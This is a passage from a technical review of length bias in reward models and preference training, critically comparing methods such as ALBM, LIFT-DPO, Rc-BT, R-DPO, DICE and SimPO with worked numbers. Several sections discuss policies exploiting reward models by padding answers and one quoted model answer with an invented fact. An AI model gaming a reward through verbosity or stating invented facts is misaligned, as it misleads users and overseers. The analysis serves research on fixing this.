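The least-squares line through the four original scores rises by 0.5 for every 100 tokens, mainly because the explanations are longer and score higher than the facts. Within each prompt, the answer that is 100 tokens longer scores only 0.1 higher. Subtracting the line reduces the pooled correlation between length and score to zero, but the longer answer to each prompt then scores 0.4 less than the shorter one.

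In both cases, best-of-N selection would originally have picked the longer answer and now picks the shorter one. It never compares an answer to a factual question with an explanation, so the pooled correlation has no bearing on what it selects. The same is true of DPO pairs, each of which has two answers to one prompt.

In reinforcement learning with a KL term, adding the same bonus to every answer to a prompt also leaves the best policy unchanged. It doesn't change the reward-model loss either, so some of the variation in reward between prompts that shapes the fitted curve may be arbitrary.

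The error can also go in the other direction. On GSM8K, all five reward models had a positive correlation between reward and length within prompts after the subtraction, and for four of them it was stronger than before. This may be because harder problems have longer solutions and lower scores. The pooled curve would then fall with length, and subtracting it would give longer solutions a bonus.

On AlpacaEval, the length-controlled win rate of the selected answers was lower than with the uncorrected reward model in two cases and higher in two others. On GSM8K, accuracy fell by 3.6 points in one case. Lamparth and colleagues count two of the declines as real failures after allowing for noise, although both would count as successes if judged by the pooled correlation.

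These results are compatible with the earlier DPO gains, since Lamparth and colleagues tested different reward models and did not train policies on the corrected scores. The results may differ because the reward models favoured length to different degrees before correction. If the five models in the re-evaluation had little length bias within prompts, a steep curve fitted to pooled answers could easily overcorrect them. The same kind of curve might have suited FsfairX and GRM if their bias within prompts was stronger. Huang and colleagues found that their correction reverses few preferences when a reward model has little length bias, but they measured that bias on pooled answers, which could make a nearly unbiased model look strongly biased.

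A more suitable curve would relate differences in reward to differences in length among answers to the same prompt. In the example above, it would subtract 0.1 per 100 tokens and leave each pair tied. Huang and colleagues did something similar to correct GPT-4's verdicts on AlpacaEval, fitting the difference between two answers' scores as a function of the difference between their lengths. For reward models, Lamparth and colleagues recommend a centred correction that stays the same when all the scores for a prompt shift by the same amount.

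FiMi-RM also computes its correlation over a whole training batch, so it mixes answers to different prompts. However, its debiasing loss includes the ordinary comparison between two answers to one prompt, which should discourage the reward model from overcorrecting. The accuracies Zhao and colleagues report are consistent with this. On held-out pairs, FiMi-RM scored the longer answer higher about 57% of the time with Qwen and 54% with Gemma, close to the 58% of pairs in which the longer answer was labelled better. It removed most of the ordinary reward models' excess preference for length, with at most a slight overcorrection for Gemma. These pairs come from a fixed dataset, though, and the result might differ on the policy's own answers.

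## Making the preferred length depend on the prompt

Most of the corrections so far aim to remove the effect of length on the reward for every prompt. Bu and colleagues argue that this is also a mistake, because people want different lengths for different requests. In their examples, someone who asks for an explanation at a five-year-old's level usually wants detail, while someone who asks what gives garlic its spice wants a direct answer. A reward that ignores length doesn't credit the fuller explanation or penalise padding in the direct answer.

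Ordinary reward models may not make this distinction either, because some of them hardly use the prompt. In *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling*, Cai, Zhu and colleagues (2025) trained six reward models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters on OpenAssistant pairs, then replaced every prompt in the test set with "empty prompt". The models still preferred the same answer in 88% to 92% of pairs, and their average accuracy rose slightly, from 60.1% to 61.6%. These were weak models, since always choosing the longer answer would have been right 59.8% of the time, but a model that ranks answers almost the same way without the prompt can't be adjusting its preferred length to the request.

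The main objection to a prompt-dependent reward is that the policy can exploit length again as soon as length earns reward. Preference labels also do not separate a real need for detail from a bias that varies by topic. If labellers prefer longer legal answers because they cannot check them, the reward model will learn to reward length on legal prompts, just as it would if readers needed the detail. A test set whose labels share this bias would not reveal the mistake.

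The prompt may also leave the desired length unclear. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* gives the example of a request for information about the tennis player Coco Gauff, which a few sentences or several pages could satisfy. The right length might depend on whether the user is listening to the answer, reading it on a phone or reading it on a laptop. The paper's solution is to state the length in the prompt. However, obeying a stated limit is a different skill from choosing a suitable length when the prompt gives none, and a model may be good at only one of them.

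### ALBM: a learned weight on length

Bu and colleagues' method, adaptive length bias mitigation (ALBM), tries to teach the reward model to choose. It keeps ODIN's quality and length heads and adds a third head, which reads only the prompt and outputs a weight $w(x)$. The reward is

$$r(x,y) = r^Q(x,y) + w(x)\,r^L(x,y)$$

In the earlier ODIN example, answer $A$ had a quality score of 1.0 and a length score of 1.2, while the shorter answer $B$ had 1.4 and 0.3. With a weight of 0.2 on the length score, $B$ wins by 1.46 to 1.24, but with a weight of 0.8, $A$ wins by 1.96 to 1.64.

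The main training loss fits this combined reward to the preference labels. ALBM also uses ODIN's length and orthogonality losses, and it trains the quality and length heads separately to predict the labels. The training data has no labels for how much detail each prompt needs, so the third head has to learn this from which answers were preferred on similar prompts. During PPO, ALBM trains the policy on the combined reward, whereas ODIN discards the length head.

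This formula lets the prompt determine how much extra length is rewarded, but it does not set a target length. If the length score rises steadily with the number of tokens, any positive weight means that every additional token raises the reward, and only the quality score and the KL term limit length. Bu and colleagues used a small KL weight, $\beta = 0.007$. Under the exact solution given in the first section, an unearned bonus of 0.0001 per token would multiply an answer's relative probability by about 4 for every extra 100 tokens. PPO may not get that far in practice, but the objection about renewed exploitation still applies to this design.

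On WebGPT, ALBM agreed with 63.2% of the labels, compared with 62.2% for an ordinary reward model, 59.1% for one trained on balanced data and 57.9% for ODIN. Bu and colleagues also tried two other datasets and two other base models. ALBM was more accurate than both other corrections in all five settings, but it beat the ordinary reward model in only two. It therefore seems to avoid most of the loss of accuracy that the other corrections cause, but it doesn't reliably improve on the ordinary model.

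They also report errors separately for two groups of WebGPT pairs, which they call length-sensitive and length-neutral.

| Error rate on WebGPT (%) | Longer answer won ("length-sensitive") | Shorter answer won ("length-neutral") |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 19 | 64 |
| Balanced data | 44 | 37 |
| ODIN | 45 | 39 |
| ALBM | 30 | 47 |

The names are misleading because the groups depend on which answer won, not on what the prompt asks for. The same prompt could fall into either group, depending on the answers being compared. As Zhao and colleagues point out, a length-biased reward model trivially does well on pairs where the longer answer won. A model that gave every prompt the same moderate bonus for length could also have error rates between those of the ordinary reward model and ODIN, so these error rates do not show that the weight adapts to the prompt.

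In another experiment, Bu and colleagues tested adaptation more directly, using pairs on four topics (academia, cooking, baking and legal advice) from SHP, a set of human preferences. They lengthened the chosen answers and shortened the rejected ones, then did the reverse, and measured how much the reward model's accuracy changed. The ordinary reward model's accuracy changed a lot on every topic, and ODIN's changed less. For ALBM, the change varied by topic and followed the correlation between length and human ratings more closely than for the other two models. This supports the idea behind ALBM, but four topics is a small sample, and matching the average preference on a topic is easier than judging individual prompts.

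### What happened to the policy

Bu and colleagues' PPO experiment, described earlier for ODIN, also included ALBM. The ALBM policy's answers averaged 228 tokens, about halfway between the starting model's 198 and the ordinary policy's 261. GPT-4o preferred the ALBM policy's answer in 37% of comparisons and the ordinary policy's in 28%, and called the rest ties. A preference for length can't explain this result, since the ALBM answers were shorter on average. The policy trained on balanced data averaged only 125 tokens, and it won 25% of its comparisons with the ordinary policy and lost 45%.

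The nine-point margin could easily be due to chance. Every rate reported for the two groups of prompts is a multiple of 2%, which suggests that each group had only 50 comparisons. With 100 comparisons in total, the margin would have a standard error of about eight points. The ODIN results from the same experiment would be similarly uncertain. The comparison also uses only one run per method and one model judge, and it neither matches responses for length nor tests task accuracy.

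The prompts stated no length, so this experiment tests how the policy sets length on its own. But an average of 228 tokens does not show whether the policy gave longer answers to the prompts where people wanted them. A policy that added 30 tokens to every answer would have the same average. Comparing the length of each answer with the length people want for that prompt would be much more informative.

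### LIFT-DPO: training on stated limits

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* instead trains models to obey the user. Its method, length-instruction fine-tuning (LIFT), turns ordinary preference pairs into pairs with explicit limits. The researchers, at Meta and New York University, started with 3,200 OpenAssistant pairs and dropped 223 whose answers differed by fewer than ten words. They made two copies of each remaining pair and placed a sentence such as "Answer the following instruction using 120 words or less" before the prompt:

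- In one copy, the limit is ten words more than the longer answer. Both answers obey it, so the original label stands.
- In the other copy, the limit is a random number between the two lengths. Only the shorter answer obeys it, so the shorter answer wins.

Suppose the chosen answer has 150 words and the rejected one has 90. The chosen answer still wins under a limit of 160 words, but loses under a limit of 120. If the chosen answer had been the shorter one, it would win both times. The label therefore reverses only when the original winner was longer, which was the case for 1,894 pairs. (The paper gives the number of reversals as 1,083, but that is its count of pairs where the winner was already shorter.)

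The researchers then ran DPO on the original and new pairs together, a method they call LIFT-DPO. They tested whether responses stayed within the word limits described earlier on 802 AlpacaEval prompts, and also ran the standard AlpacaEval without limits.

| Starting model | Answers over a stated limit (%), before → DPO → LIFT-DPO | Words with no limit, DPO → LIFT-DPO | Length-controlled win rate with no limit (%), DPO → LIFT-DPO |
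|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, base | 62.6 → 65.8 → 7.1 | 211 → 220 | 13.1 → 15.4 |
| Llama 2 70B Chat | 28.2 → 15.1 → 2.7 | 218 → 242 | 23.3 → 20.5 |
| Llama 3 8B, base | 71.6 → 58.1 → 6.1 | 188 → 158 | 13.9 → 15.7 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 7.0 → 7.1 → 3.1 | 308 → 285 | 26.3 → 26.5 |

LIFT-DPO greatly reduced violations for three of the four models, and the fourth rarely exceeded the limits to begin with. The improvement also held at limits much tighter than most of those in the training data. As the test limits shrank in steps to a tenth of their original size, the Llama 2 base model trained with ordinary DPO broke nearly all of them, while the LIFT-DPO version broke fewer than 10% at every step.

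The win rate under stated limits also rose, from 4.6% to 13.6% for the Llama 2 base model. An answer over the limit loses automatically, so better compliance alone could produce such a gain. Dividing the win rate by the share of answers within the limit gives similar results for ordinary DPO (13.5%) and LIFT-DPO (14.6%). For the other three models, the difference is at most 2.5 points. These comparisons are imperfect because the two versions kept within the limit on different prompts. Still, they suggest that LIFT-DPO trained the models to comply with limits without making the answers within those limits much better or worse.

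When the prompt stated no limit, training the models to obey length limits made answers longer for both Llama 2 models and shorter for both Llama 3 models. The paper describes performance without limits as comparable to ordinary DPO, which is roughly right, although the length-controlled win rate fell by 2.8 points for Llama 2 Chat and the raw win rate fell by 3.1 points for Llama 3 Instruct. Unsurprisingly, the models did not learn to choose better lengths. The only training pairs without a limit were the original ones, with their original labels, and the new pairs contain no information about which length suits a prompt that doesn't mention one.

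Developers could narrow the gap between the two skills by stating a general policy on length. The system prompt of Claude 3, Anthropic's 2024 model family, asked for concise answers to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. With such a policy, a model still has to judge how complex a question is, but it doesn't have to guess what the developer wants. LIFT doesn't train models to follow such policies, because it always states the limit as a maximum word count in the same fixed sentence. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* reported in 2024 that there was no known systematic evaluation of such system prompts.

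### Rc-BT: one answer, two prompts

Cai and colleagues object to LIFT's reversed pairs. In each of them, the winner is the answer that people had judged worse, so a model that overlooks the limit learns to prefer worse answers. Their alternative, the response-conditioned Bradley-Terry model (Rc-BT), avoids this by keeping the answer fixed and comparing two prompts:

$$P(x_1 \succ x_2 \mid y) = \sigma\big(r(x_1,y) - r(x_2,y)\big)$$

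The left side is the probability that answer $y$ fits prompt $x_1$ better than prompt $x_2$. Each original preference pair supplies two of these contrasts:

- The chosen answer appears with the original prompt and with a version whose length limit it breaks. The original prompt should get the higher score.
- The rejected answer appears with the original prompt and with a version whose length limit it meets. The version with the limit should get the higher score.

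In the same example, the 150-word chosen answer should score lower when the prompt adds a limit of 100 words, and the 90-word rejected answer should score higher when the prompt adds a limit of 120 words. Each comparison scores one answer under two prompts, so neither the answer's quality nor its length alone can explain the difference, and the model has to compare the length with the instruction.

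Training needs both contrasts in which a length limit lowers the score and contrasts in which it raises the score. With only one kind, the model could learn to lower, or raise, the score whenever a prompt contains a limit. When Cai and colleagues left out either kind, all four models they tried fell below 50% accuracy at recognising which of two answers obeyed a limit.

It is less obvious why these contrasts should reduce length bias when the prompt states no limit. Suppose the reward contains a fixed bonus for length, so that $r(x,y) = s(x,y) + c\,|y|$. The bonus is the same on both sides of every contrast and cancels, so the new loss does not depend directly on $c$. The training data also still includes the original pairs, with their skew. Any reduction in bias must come from how the network generalises, perhaps because it learns to check length against the prompt.

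The experiments suggest that Rc-BT makes reward models less biased by length. Cai and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite each test pair twice, so that the better answer was shorter in one version and longer in the other, while the meaning stayed about the same. Always choosing the longer answer would be right half the time. Across six models, ordinary reward models scored 54% to 61%, ODIN scored 56% to 68%, and reward models trained with Rc-BT scored 70% to 73%. This tests whether a reward model ignores length when the prompt doesn't mention it, which is almost the opposite of what ALBM tries to achieve. It doesn't test whether the model follows length limits, because the prompts had none, or whether it can choose a suitable length, because the correct answer is the same at both lengths.

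Cai and colleagues also used two of these reward models to train a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen policy with PPO. Compared with ordinary reward models, Rc-BT made the answers 54% shorter in both cases. It also raised the policy's win rate against its starting model on AlpacaEval prompts without length limits, from 38% to 44% with the smaller reward model and from 40% to 49% with the larger one. ODIN came second both times, at 42% and 45%. None of these rates exceeds 50%, so unless ties were common, PPO did not improve on the starting model with any of the rewards.

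The DPO version, Rc-DPO, applies the same contrasts to the policy. A policy gives the probability of an answer given a prompt, but the contrasts need the reverse. Bayes' rule lets Cai and colleagues use the joint probability of prompt and answer instead, because the probability of the answer by itself cancels:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\Big(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_1,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_1,y)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(x_2,y)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(x_2,y)}\Big)$$

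Here $x_1$ is the prompt that should fit better. The joint probability includes the probability of the prompt, so training may partly change how likely certain prompts are, which does not directly improve the answers.

Cai and colleagues compared Rc-DPO with ordinary DPO and with LIFT-plus, their extension of LIFT that adds minimum lengths. The table shows each policy's win rate against its own starting model on prompts without length limits. The brackets show the change in answer length relative to ordinary DPO.

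| Starting model | Ordinary DPO | LIFT-plus | Rc-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, base | 33.5% | 31.7% (−64%) | 45.4% (−60%) |
| Qwen2.5 7B Instruct | 28.4% | 25.7% (−25%) | 44.6% (−13%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 46.3% | 40.2% (−64%) | 58.1% (−54%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 42.5% | 47.9% (−38%) | 64.3% (−17%) |

Rc-DPO's gains of 12 to 22 points are large, and its answers were shorter than those from ordinary DPO, so any bias toward longer answers in the judge would have counted against it. But ordinary DPO won less than half the time against every starting model, which suggests that it was a weak baseline in these experiments. Rc-DPO also had the advantage of training on about twice as many pairs.

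LIFT-plus did worse than ordinary DPO in three of the four cases, which fits Cai and colleagues' objection to reversed labels. The Meta experiments found no consistent loss with the original LIFT, so the damage may depend on the added minimum lengths or the training settings. Part of it may also come from the judge favouring longer answers, since LIFT-plus produced the shortest answers of the three methods in every case.

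## R-DPO: a length penalty inside the DPO loss

R-DPO, or length-regularised DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss and keeps the original training pairs, whereas LIFT and Rc-DPO add new comparisons to the data. Trying R-DPO therefore takes little extra code and almost no extra compute. Park and colleagues proposed it in 2024, in the same paper that reported DPO doubling the length of answers.

### Deriving the extra term

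The derivation follows the one for DPO, except that the policy now pays a price of $\alpha$ for every token it writes:

$$J_\alpha(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y) - \alpha|y|\big] - \beta\,\mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\big]$$

Here $r$ is still the reward that explains the labellers' choices, including any liking they have for long answers. The penalty only changes what the policy should maximise. The exact solution has the same form as before, with $r(x,y)-\alpha|y|$ in place of $r(x,y)$:

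$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{1}{\beta}\big(r(x,y)-\alpha|y|\big)\Big)$$

Solving for the reward moves the penalty to the other side, where it becomes positive:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x) + \alpha|y|$$

As in DPO, $Z(x)$ cancels when Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt. With $\hat r_\theta$ as the implicit reward, the loss is

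$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{R-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(\hat r_\theta(x,y_w) - \hat r_\theta(x,y_l) + \alpha|y_w| - \alpha|y_l|\big)\big]$$

The sign of the new term is correct, even though it seems to favour pairs with long chosen answers. The lengths in the dataset are fixed, so the policy cannot reduce the loss by changing them. When the labeller chose the longer answer, the length term already accounts for part of that choice, leaving less for the implicit reward to explain. Shen and colleagues' bias-only expert plays the same role in a product of experts. Here the expert is a formula with a single number, so it cannot accidentally learn about content, but it also cannot learn how strong the bias is.

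### How the penalty reweights pairs

Let $m$ be the argument of the logistic function for one pair. The pair's weight in the gradient is $\beta(1-\sigma(m))$. At the start of training, the policy equals the reference model, so both implicit rewards are zero and $m$ equals the length term.

Suppose $\alpha = 0.01$ and the two answers have 300 and 200 tokens. If the labeller chose the longer one, $m = 0.01 \times 100 = 1$ and the weight is 0.27. If the labeller chose the shorter one, $m = -1$ and the weight is 0.73. Plain DPO gives both pairs a weight of 0.50.

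| | Weight at the start | Gap in implicit reward at which the weight falls to 0.12 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 0.50 | 2 |
| R-DPO, longer answer chosen | 0.27 | 1 |
| R-DPO, shorter answer chosen | 0.73 | 3 |

Park and colleagues describe the term as an extra learning rate for each pair. The last column shows that it also changes the target of training, because the policy must separate the two answers three times as far when the shorter answer won as when the longer answer won.

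Setting $\alpha = 0.01$ means assuming that when two answers deserve equal implicit rewards but one is 100 tokens longer, labellers will pick the longer one 73% of the time. If their real bias is weaker, or if longer answers win because they are better, R-DPO trains the policy to prefer the shorter of two equally good answers. Balancing the data can overcorrect in the same way, but the labels at least determine the size of the correction. With R-DPO, developers have to train several policies to find a suitable $\alpha$.

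The penalty's effect also depends on $\beta$. In the exact solution, the penalty multiplies an answer's probability by $\exp(-\alpha|y|/\beta)$. With $\alpha = 0.01$, ten extra tokens multiply the relative probability by 0.82 when $\beta = 0.5$, by 0.37 when $\beta = 0.1$ and by 0.14 when $\beta = 0.05$. Training on a finite set of pairs won't reproduce these factors exactly, but the same $\alpha$ should shorten answers more when $\beta$ is lower.

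### Experiments on dialogues and summaries

Park and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia 2.8B, an open research model, separately on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues (HH) and the TL;DR summaries. They then trained it with $\beta$ at 0.05, 0.1 and 0.5, comparing plain DPO at each value with two strengths of penalty, 0.005 and 0.01 on HH and probably 0.02 and 0.05 on TL;DR. (One passage gives 0.2 and 0.5 for TL;DR, but the smaller values appear elsewhere in the paper.) The trained models answered 256 held-out prompts per dataset, and GPT-4 compared each answer with the chosen answer in the data.

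Chosen answers are only about a twentieth of a standard deviation longer than rejected ones on HH and a fifth on TL;DR, yet models trained with plain DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. With R-DPO, answers were still somewhat longer than the fine-tuned starting model's, but much closer to them in length than plain DPO's, and they stayed within the dataset's range of lengths.

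At the same $\beta$, the penalty raised win rates slightly on HH and lowered them slightly on TL;DR, but according to Park and colleagues, neither change was statistically significant. The much larger gains they highlight, close to 20 points on HH and 15 on TL;DR, come from comparing penalised runs at a low $\beta$ with plain DPO runs at $\beta = 0.5$. They compared these runs because the answers were about the same length.

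That comparison is useful to a developer who has a target length and could reach it with either a length penalty or a high $\beta$. It favours the penalty, probably because a high $\beta$ limits everything the policy can learn, as tripling the KL weight did in Singhal and colleagues' PPO experiments. The penalised runs had indeed moved further from the reference model than the $\beta = 0.5$ runs. But the comparison does not show that adding a penalty to an existing DPO run improves it by 15 or 20 points.

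A better test of the penalty itself compares two HH runs, one with plain DPO and one with the penalty, both with $\beta = 0.1$ over two epochs. Within the first tenth of an epoch, plain DPO's answers were almost twice as long as the starting model's, and its win rate had peaked. After that, only its answer length and its distance from the reference model kept rising. The penalised run improved steadily and finished with a higher win rate than plain DPO, at almost half the length and with less than 40% of the KL divergence. Park and colleagues suggest that plain DPO quickly learned to write long answers, which raised its win rate with GPT-4 as judge, and then failed to learn subtler features of good answers. This fits the curves, but there was only one run of each kind, and comparing final win rates favours R-DPO because plain DPO had peaked much earlier.

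None of these tests has known answers, so a confidently wrong answer can still win. The paper prints several R-DPO answers that GPT-4 preferred to the dataset's own answers. In one, the model tells a user that hiring a U-Haul van requires "a minimum of 2.5 years of driving experience", which appears to be invented.

### The disputed loss on TL;DR

Lamparth and colleagues disagree that the drop in win rate on TL;DR is insignificant. They estimate that at $\beta = 0.05$ it falls significantly, from about 56% with plain DPO to about 45% and 44% with the two penalties, while the changes on HH and at other values of $\beta$ stay within two standard errors.

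A rough calculation supports them. With 256 prompts, each win rate has a standard error of about 3 points, and the difference between two independent win rates has a standard error of about 4.4 points, so a fall of 11 points is 2.5 standard errors. But the paper contains twelve such comparisons between a penalised and an unpenalised run, which makes one large difference less surprising than it would be in a single comparison. The second penalty adds little confirmation, because both declines are measured against the same plain DPO run. If that run happened to score well, both penalties would look harmful. Only repeated training runs could settle this, and Park and colleagues trained each setting once.

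The drop is plausible, since the penalty should have its strongest effect at $\beta = 0.05$ and a summary that is already short has little padding to remove. GPT-4's preference for longer answers could also explain some of it. The penalised runs at $\beta = 0.05$ are among those that beat plain DPO at $\beta = 0.5$ by nearly 15 points, so whether R-DPO looks harmful or helpful on TL;DR depends on which plain DPO run it is compared with.

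### Tests on other models

In an appendix, Park and colleagues also tried Phi-2, a 2.7-billion-parameter model from Microsoft, on UltraFeedback, a large set of model-written answers ranked by a GPT model. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $\beta = 0.1$, the average MT-Bench answer shortened from 276 tokens to 269, compared with 252 before preference training, and the score moved from 6.48 to 6.50. They count both changes as small gains, but differences this small could easily be noise. The weak effect is surprising because, with this $\alpha$, a pair whose chosen answer is 100 tokens longer starts with a weight below 0.01, so it has almost no influence on training at first.

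A different team tested R-DPO on a larger model. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, the paper that introduced LIFT, includes a run on Llama 2 70B, which is 25 times the size of Pythia 2.8B. According to Lamparth and colleagues, answers became shorter, the length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval stayed flat or fell, and the MT-Bench score fell. The MT-Bench judge does not adjust for length, so the lower score may partly reflect a preference for longer answers. The length-controlled result is harder to dismiss. The experiment therefore replicates the reduction in length but gives no sign of better quality, although it also lacks repeated runs.

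### Length in the implicit reward

Park and colleagues attribute DPO's long answers to extrapolation, because the implicit reward correlates with length on policy samples but hardly at all on the dataset. They measured this by fitting a straight line between reward and length. On the dataset, a strong length penalty turned the relationship negative. On policy samples, they report that length explained 30% to 46% of the variance in reward, a correlation of about 0.55 to 0.68.

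Lamparth and colleagues give a lower range, 19% to 37%, for 11 of the 12 penalised settings. The two ranges need not conflict, because the higher one describes runs at $\beta = 0.1$, including plain DPO, while the lower one covers penalised runs at every $\beta$. Under either range, the penalty shortened answers without removing the correlation.

Extrapolation may not explain all of this correlation, because some would appear on policy samples even if the policy had no preference about length at all. For text that the policy writes itself, the expected log-ratio of the next token is

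$$\mathbb{E}_{y_t\sim\pi_\theta}\!\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}\right] = \mathbb{D}_{\mathrm{KL}}\big[\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x,y_{<t})\big] \;\geq\; 0$$

A KL divergence is never negative, so the implicit reward of the policy's own answers tends to grow with every token. A policy trained only to answer in rhyme would show the same pattern, because each rhyming line would be more probable under the policy than under the reference model. Answers from the dataset don't have this tendency built in, since they aren't sampled from the policy. The contrast between the two sets of answers is therefore weaker evidence of extrapolation than it seems, and the correlation's survival in penalised models is unsurprising.

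A 2024 experiment by Rafailov and colleagues, which Lamparth and colleagues cite, provides further evidence for a learned preference. It used beam search, which keeps several promising partial answers at each step, to look for answers with a high implicit reward under a fixed DPO policy. On TL;DR, answers became extremely long once the search kept more than five candidates. The same happened with a policy trained by PPO, so the problem may not be specific to DPO's loss.

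### Repeated rounds of DPO

Many developers run DPO in several rounds. In each round they sample answers from the latest policy, label the best and worst, and train on the new pairs, often with the latest policy as the new reference model. This keeps the data close to the policy's current output, but it can compound a length bias. If the labels favour long answers, the next policy produces longer ones, and these become the candidates for the next round. If the reference model is updated too, it also becomes more verbose, so the KL term no longer pulls answers back towards their original length.

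This could happen quickly. In the first section's example, a small unearned bonus multiplied an answer's relative probability by 2.7 for every extra 100 tokens. If the same bonus applies in every round, the factor is 7.4 after two rounds and 20 after three.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, a different team from the one behind ODIN, studied a version of this process called DICE, in which the model labels its own answers. Each round samples 16 answers per prompt and ranks them by the implicit reward left over from the previous round of DPO. Without a correction, the winning answers in the first round were on average 1,031 characters longer than the losing ones. DICE therefore ranks answers by a length-regularised reward:

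$$r_{\text{LR}}(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} - \alpha|y|$$

where $|y|$ is now the number of characters. The penalty has the same form as in R-DPO, but it acts on the labels, and the DPO loss stays as it was. This makes $\alpha$ much cheaper to choose. A random search looks for the value that brings the average difference in length between winners and losers closest to zero, which means relabelling existing answers and not training a new policy for every candidate value. The search settled on 0.023, and the average difference fell from 1,031 characters to −21.

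The table shows AlpacaEval results after one round, starting from zephyr-7B-beta, an open chat model already trained with DPO. The starting model had a length-controlled win rate of 12.7% and a raw win rate of 10.7%. In the last three rows, half of the training pairs come from the original preference data, which Chen and colleagues mix in so that the model does not forget what it learned from that data.

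| Training pairs | Penalty | Length-controlled win rate (%) | Raw win rate (%) | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New only | None | 13.3 | 15.4 | 2,570 |
| New only | Fitted | 18.9 | 19.3 | 2,109 |
| New only | Twice the fitted value | 14.4 | 9.1 | 876 |
| Half new, half original | None | 15.9 | 19.1 | 2,600 |
| Half new, half original | Fitted | 19.0 | 17.7 | 1,848 |
| Half new, half original | Twice the fitted value | 14.9 | 10.8 | 1,185 |

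With new pairs only, the fitted penalty shortened answers by 18% and both win rates rose, so AlpacaEval's length correction cannot fully explain the improvement. With the mixed data, answers became 29% shorter, the length-controlled win rate rose by 3 points and the raw rate fell by 1.4 points. Doubling the penalty shortened answers far more but lowered the raw win rate to about the starting model's level. The fitted value did well here, although making winners and losers equally long on average can overcorrect, as balancing a dataset can. Plain DPO's results on HH and TL;DR also show that a small average length difference does not guarantee that a policy will keep its answers short.

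These comparisons cover a single round, so they also don't show whether DICE stops length from compounding. When DICE started from a Llama 3 8B model trained with DPO, the length-controlled win rate rose from 18.2% to 25.1% after one round and 27.6% after two, while the raw win rate rose from 15.5% to 25.8% and then 31.0%. The raw rate climbed faster, which suggests that answers were still getting longer. Chen and colleagues also found no continued improvement beyond three rounds.

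### R-DPO over four rounds

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Online Preference Learning via Preference Feature Preservation*, tested R-DPO over repeated rounds. They began with a fine-tuned Mistral 7B model whose answers averaged 901 characters. A first round of DPO on 10,000 UltraFeedback pairs raised this to 1,409. Four more rounds, with an external reward model labelling the new answers, raised it to 1,709. When the policy's own implicit reward supplied the labels, as in DICE but without a length penalty, the average reached 2,412.

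Their own method, preference feature preservation (PFP), addresses a broader problem. Over several rounds, training can drift towards whichever feature labellers reward most often, such as depth, and neglect others, such as conciseness. PFP uses GPT-4o to infer which features explained each label in the original data, then trains a classifier to assign features to new prompts. It adjusts these assignments to keep each feature as common as it was at the start, and lists the target features in the model's system prompt.

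| After four rounds | Length-controlled win rate (%) | MT-Bench | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated DPO | 13.1 | 6.53 | 1,709 |
| With a length penalty on the labelling reward | 12.2 | 6.60 | 1,689 |
| With R-DPO | 13.1 | 6.80 | 1,613 |
| PFP | 15.2 | 6.88 | 1,187 |

R-DPO shortened answers by only 6%, undoing about a third of the growth over the four rounds, with no change in the length-controlled win rate and a higher MT-Bench score. PFP's answers were much shorter, partly because its policy came from a first round of DPO that already used system prompts. After that round, answers averaged 1,135 characters instead of 1,409, which accounts for 274 of the 426 characters separating PFP from R-DPO. PFP also trained with $\beta = 0.1$, while repeated DPO used $\beta = 0.01$, a lower value that allows answers to grow more.

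R-DPO also may not have worked as intended here. When Kim and colleagues tuned the penalty in the first of the four rounds, answers averaged 1,418 characters without it, 1,385 with a weight of 0.01, and 1,519 with a weight of 0.1. A stronger penalty should not lengthen answers. The loss printed in the paper also places the length term outside the logistic function, where it would be a constant with no effect on the gradient. This may be a misprint, but if the training code followed the formula, the small drop from 1,709 to 1,613 would be random variation between runs. The result is therefore weak evidence that R-DPO fails over repeated rounds and gives no evidence that it succeeds.

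## SimPO and length-normalised DPO

R-DPO adds an explicit penalty for each token. Another common change to the loss is to divide each answer's score by its number of tokens. Length-normalised DPO does this with DPO's implicit reward. SimPO (simple preference optimisation) drops the reference model and uses the policy's own log-probability, divided by the number of tokens, as the score.

In SimPO's original results, its answers were longer than DPO's in three of the four settings tested. That doesn't fit well with the common view that dividing by length is itself a cure for length bias. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), for example, lists among SimPO's advantages that dividing by length "naturally prevents length bias".

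### The two losses

Length-normalised DPO keeps the implicit reward $\hat r_\theta$ and divides it by the answer's length:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LN-DPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_w)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\hat r_\theta(x,y_l)}{|y_l|}\right)\right]$$

Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, replaced the implicit reward with the policy's mean log-probability per token, multiplied by $\beta$:

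$$r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y) = \frac{\beta}{|y|}\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$$

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\big[\log\sigma\big(r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_w) - r_{\text{SimPO}}(x,y_l) - \gamma\big)\big]$$

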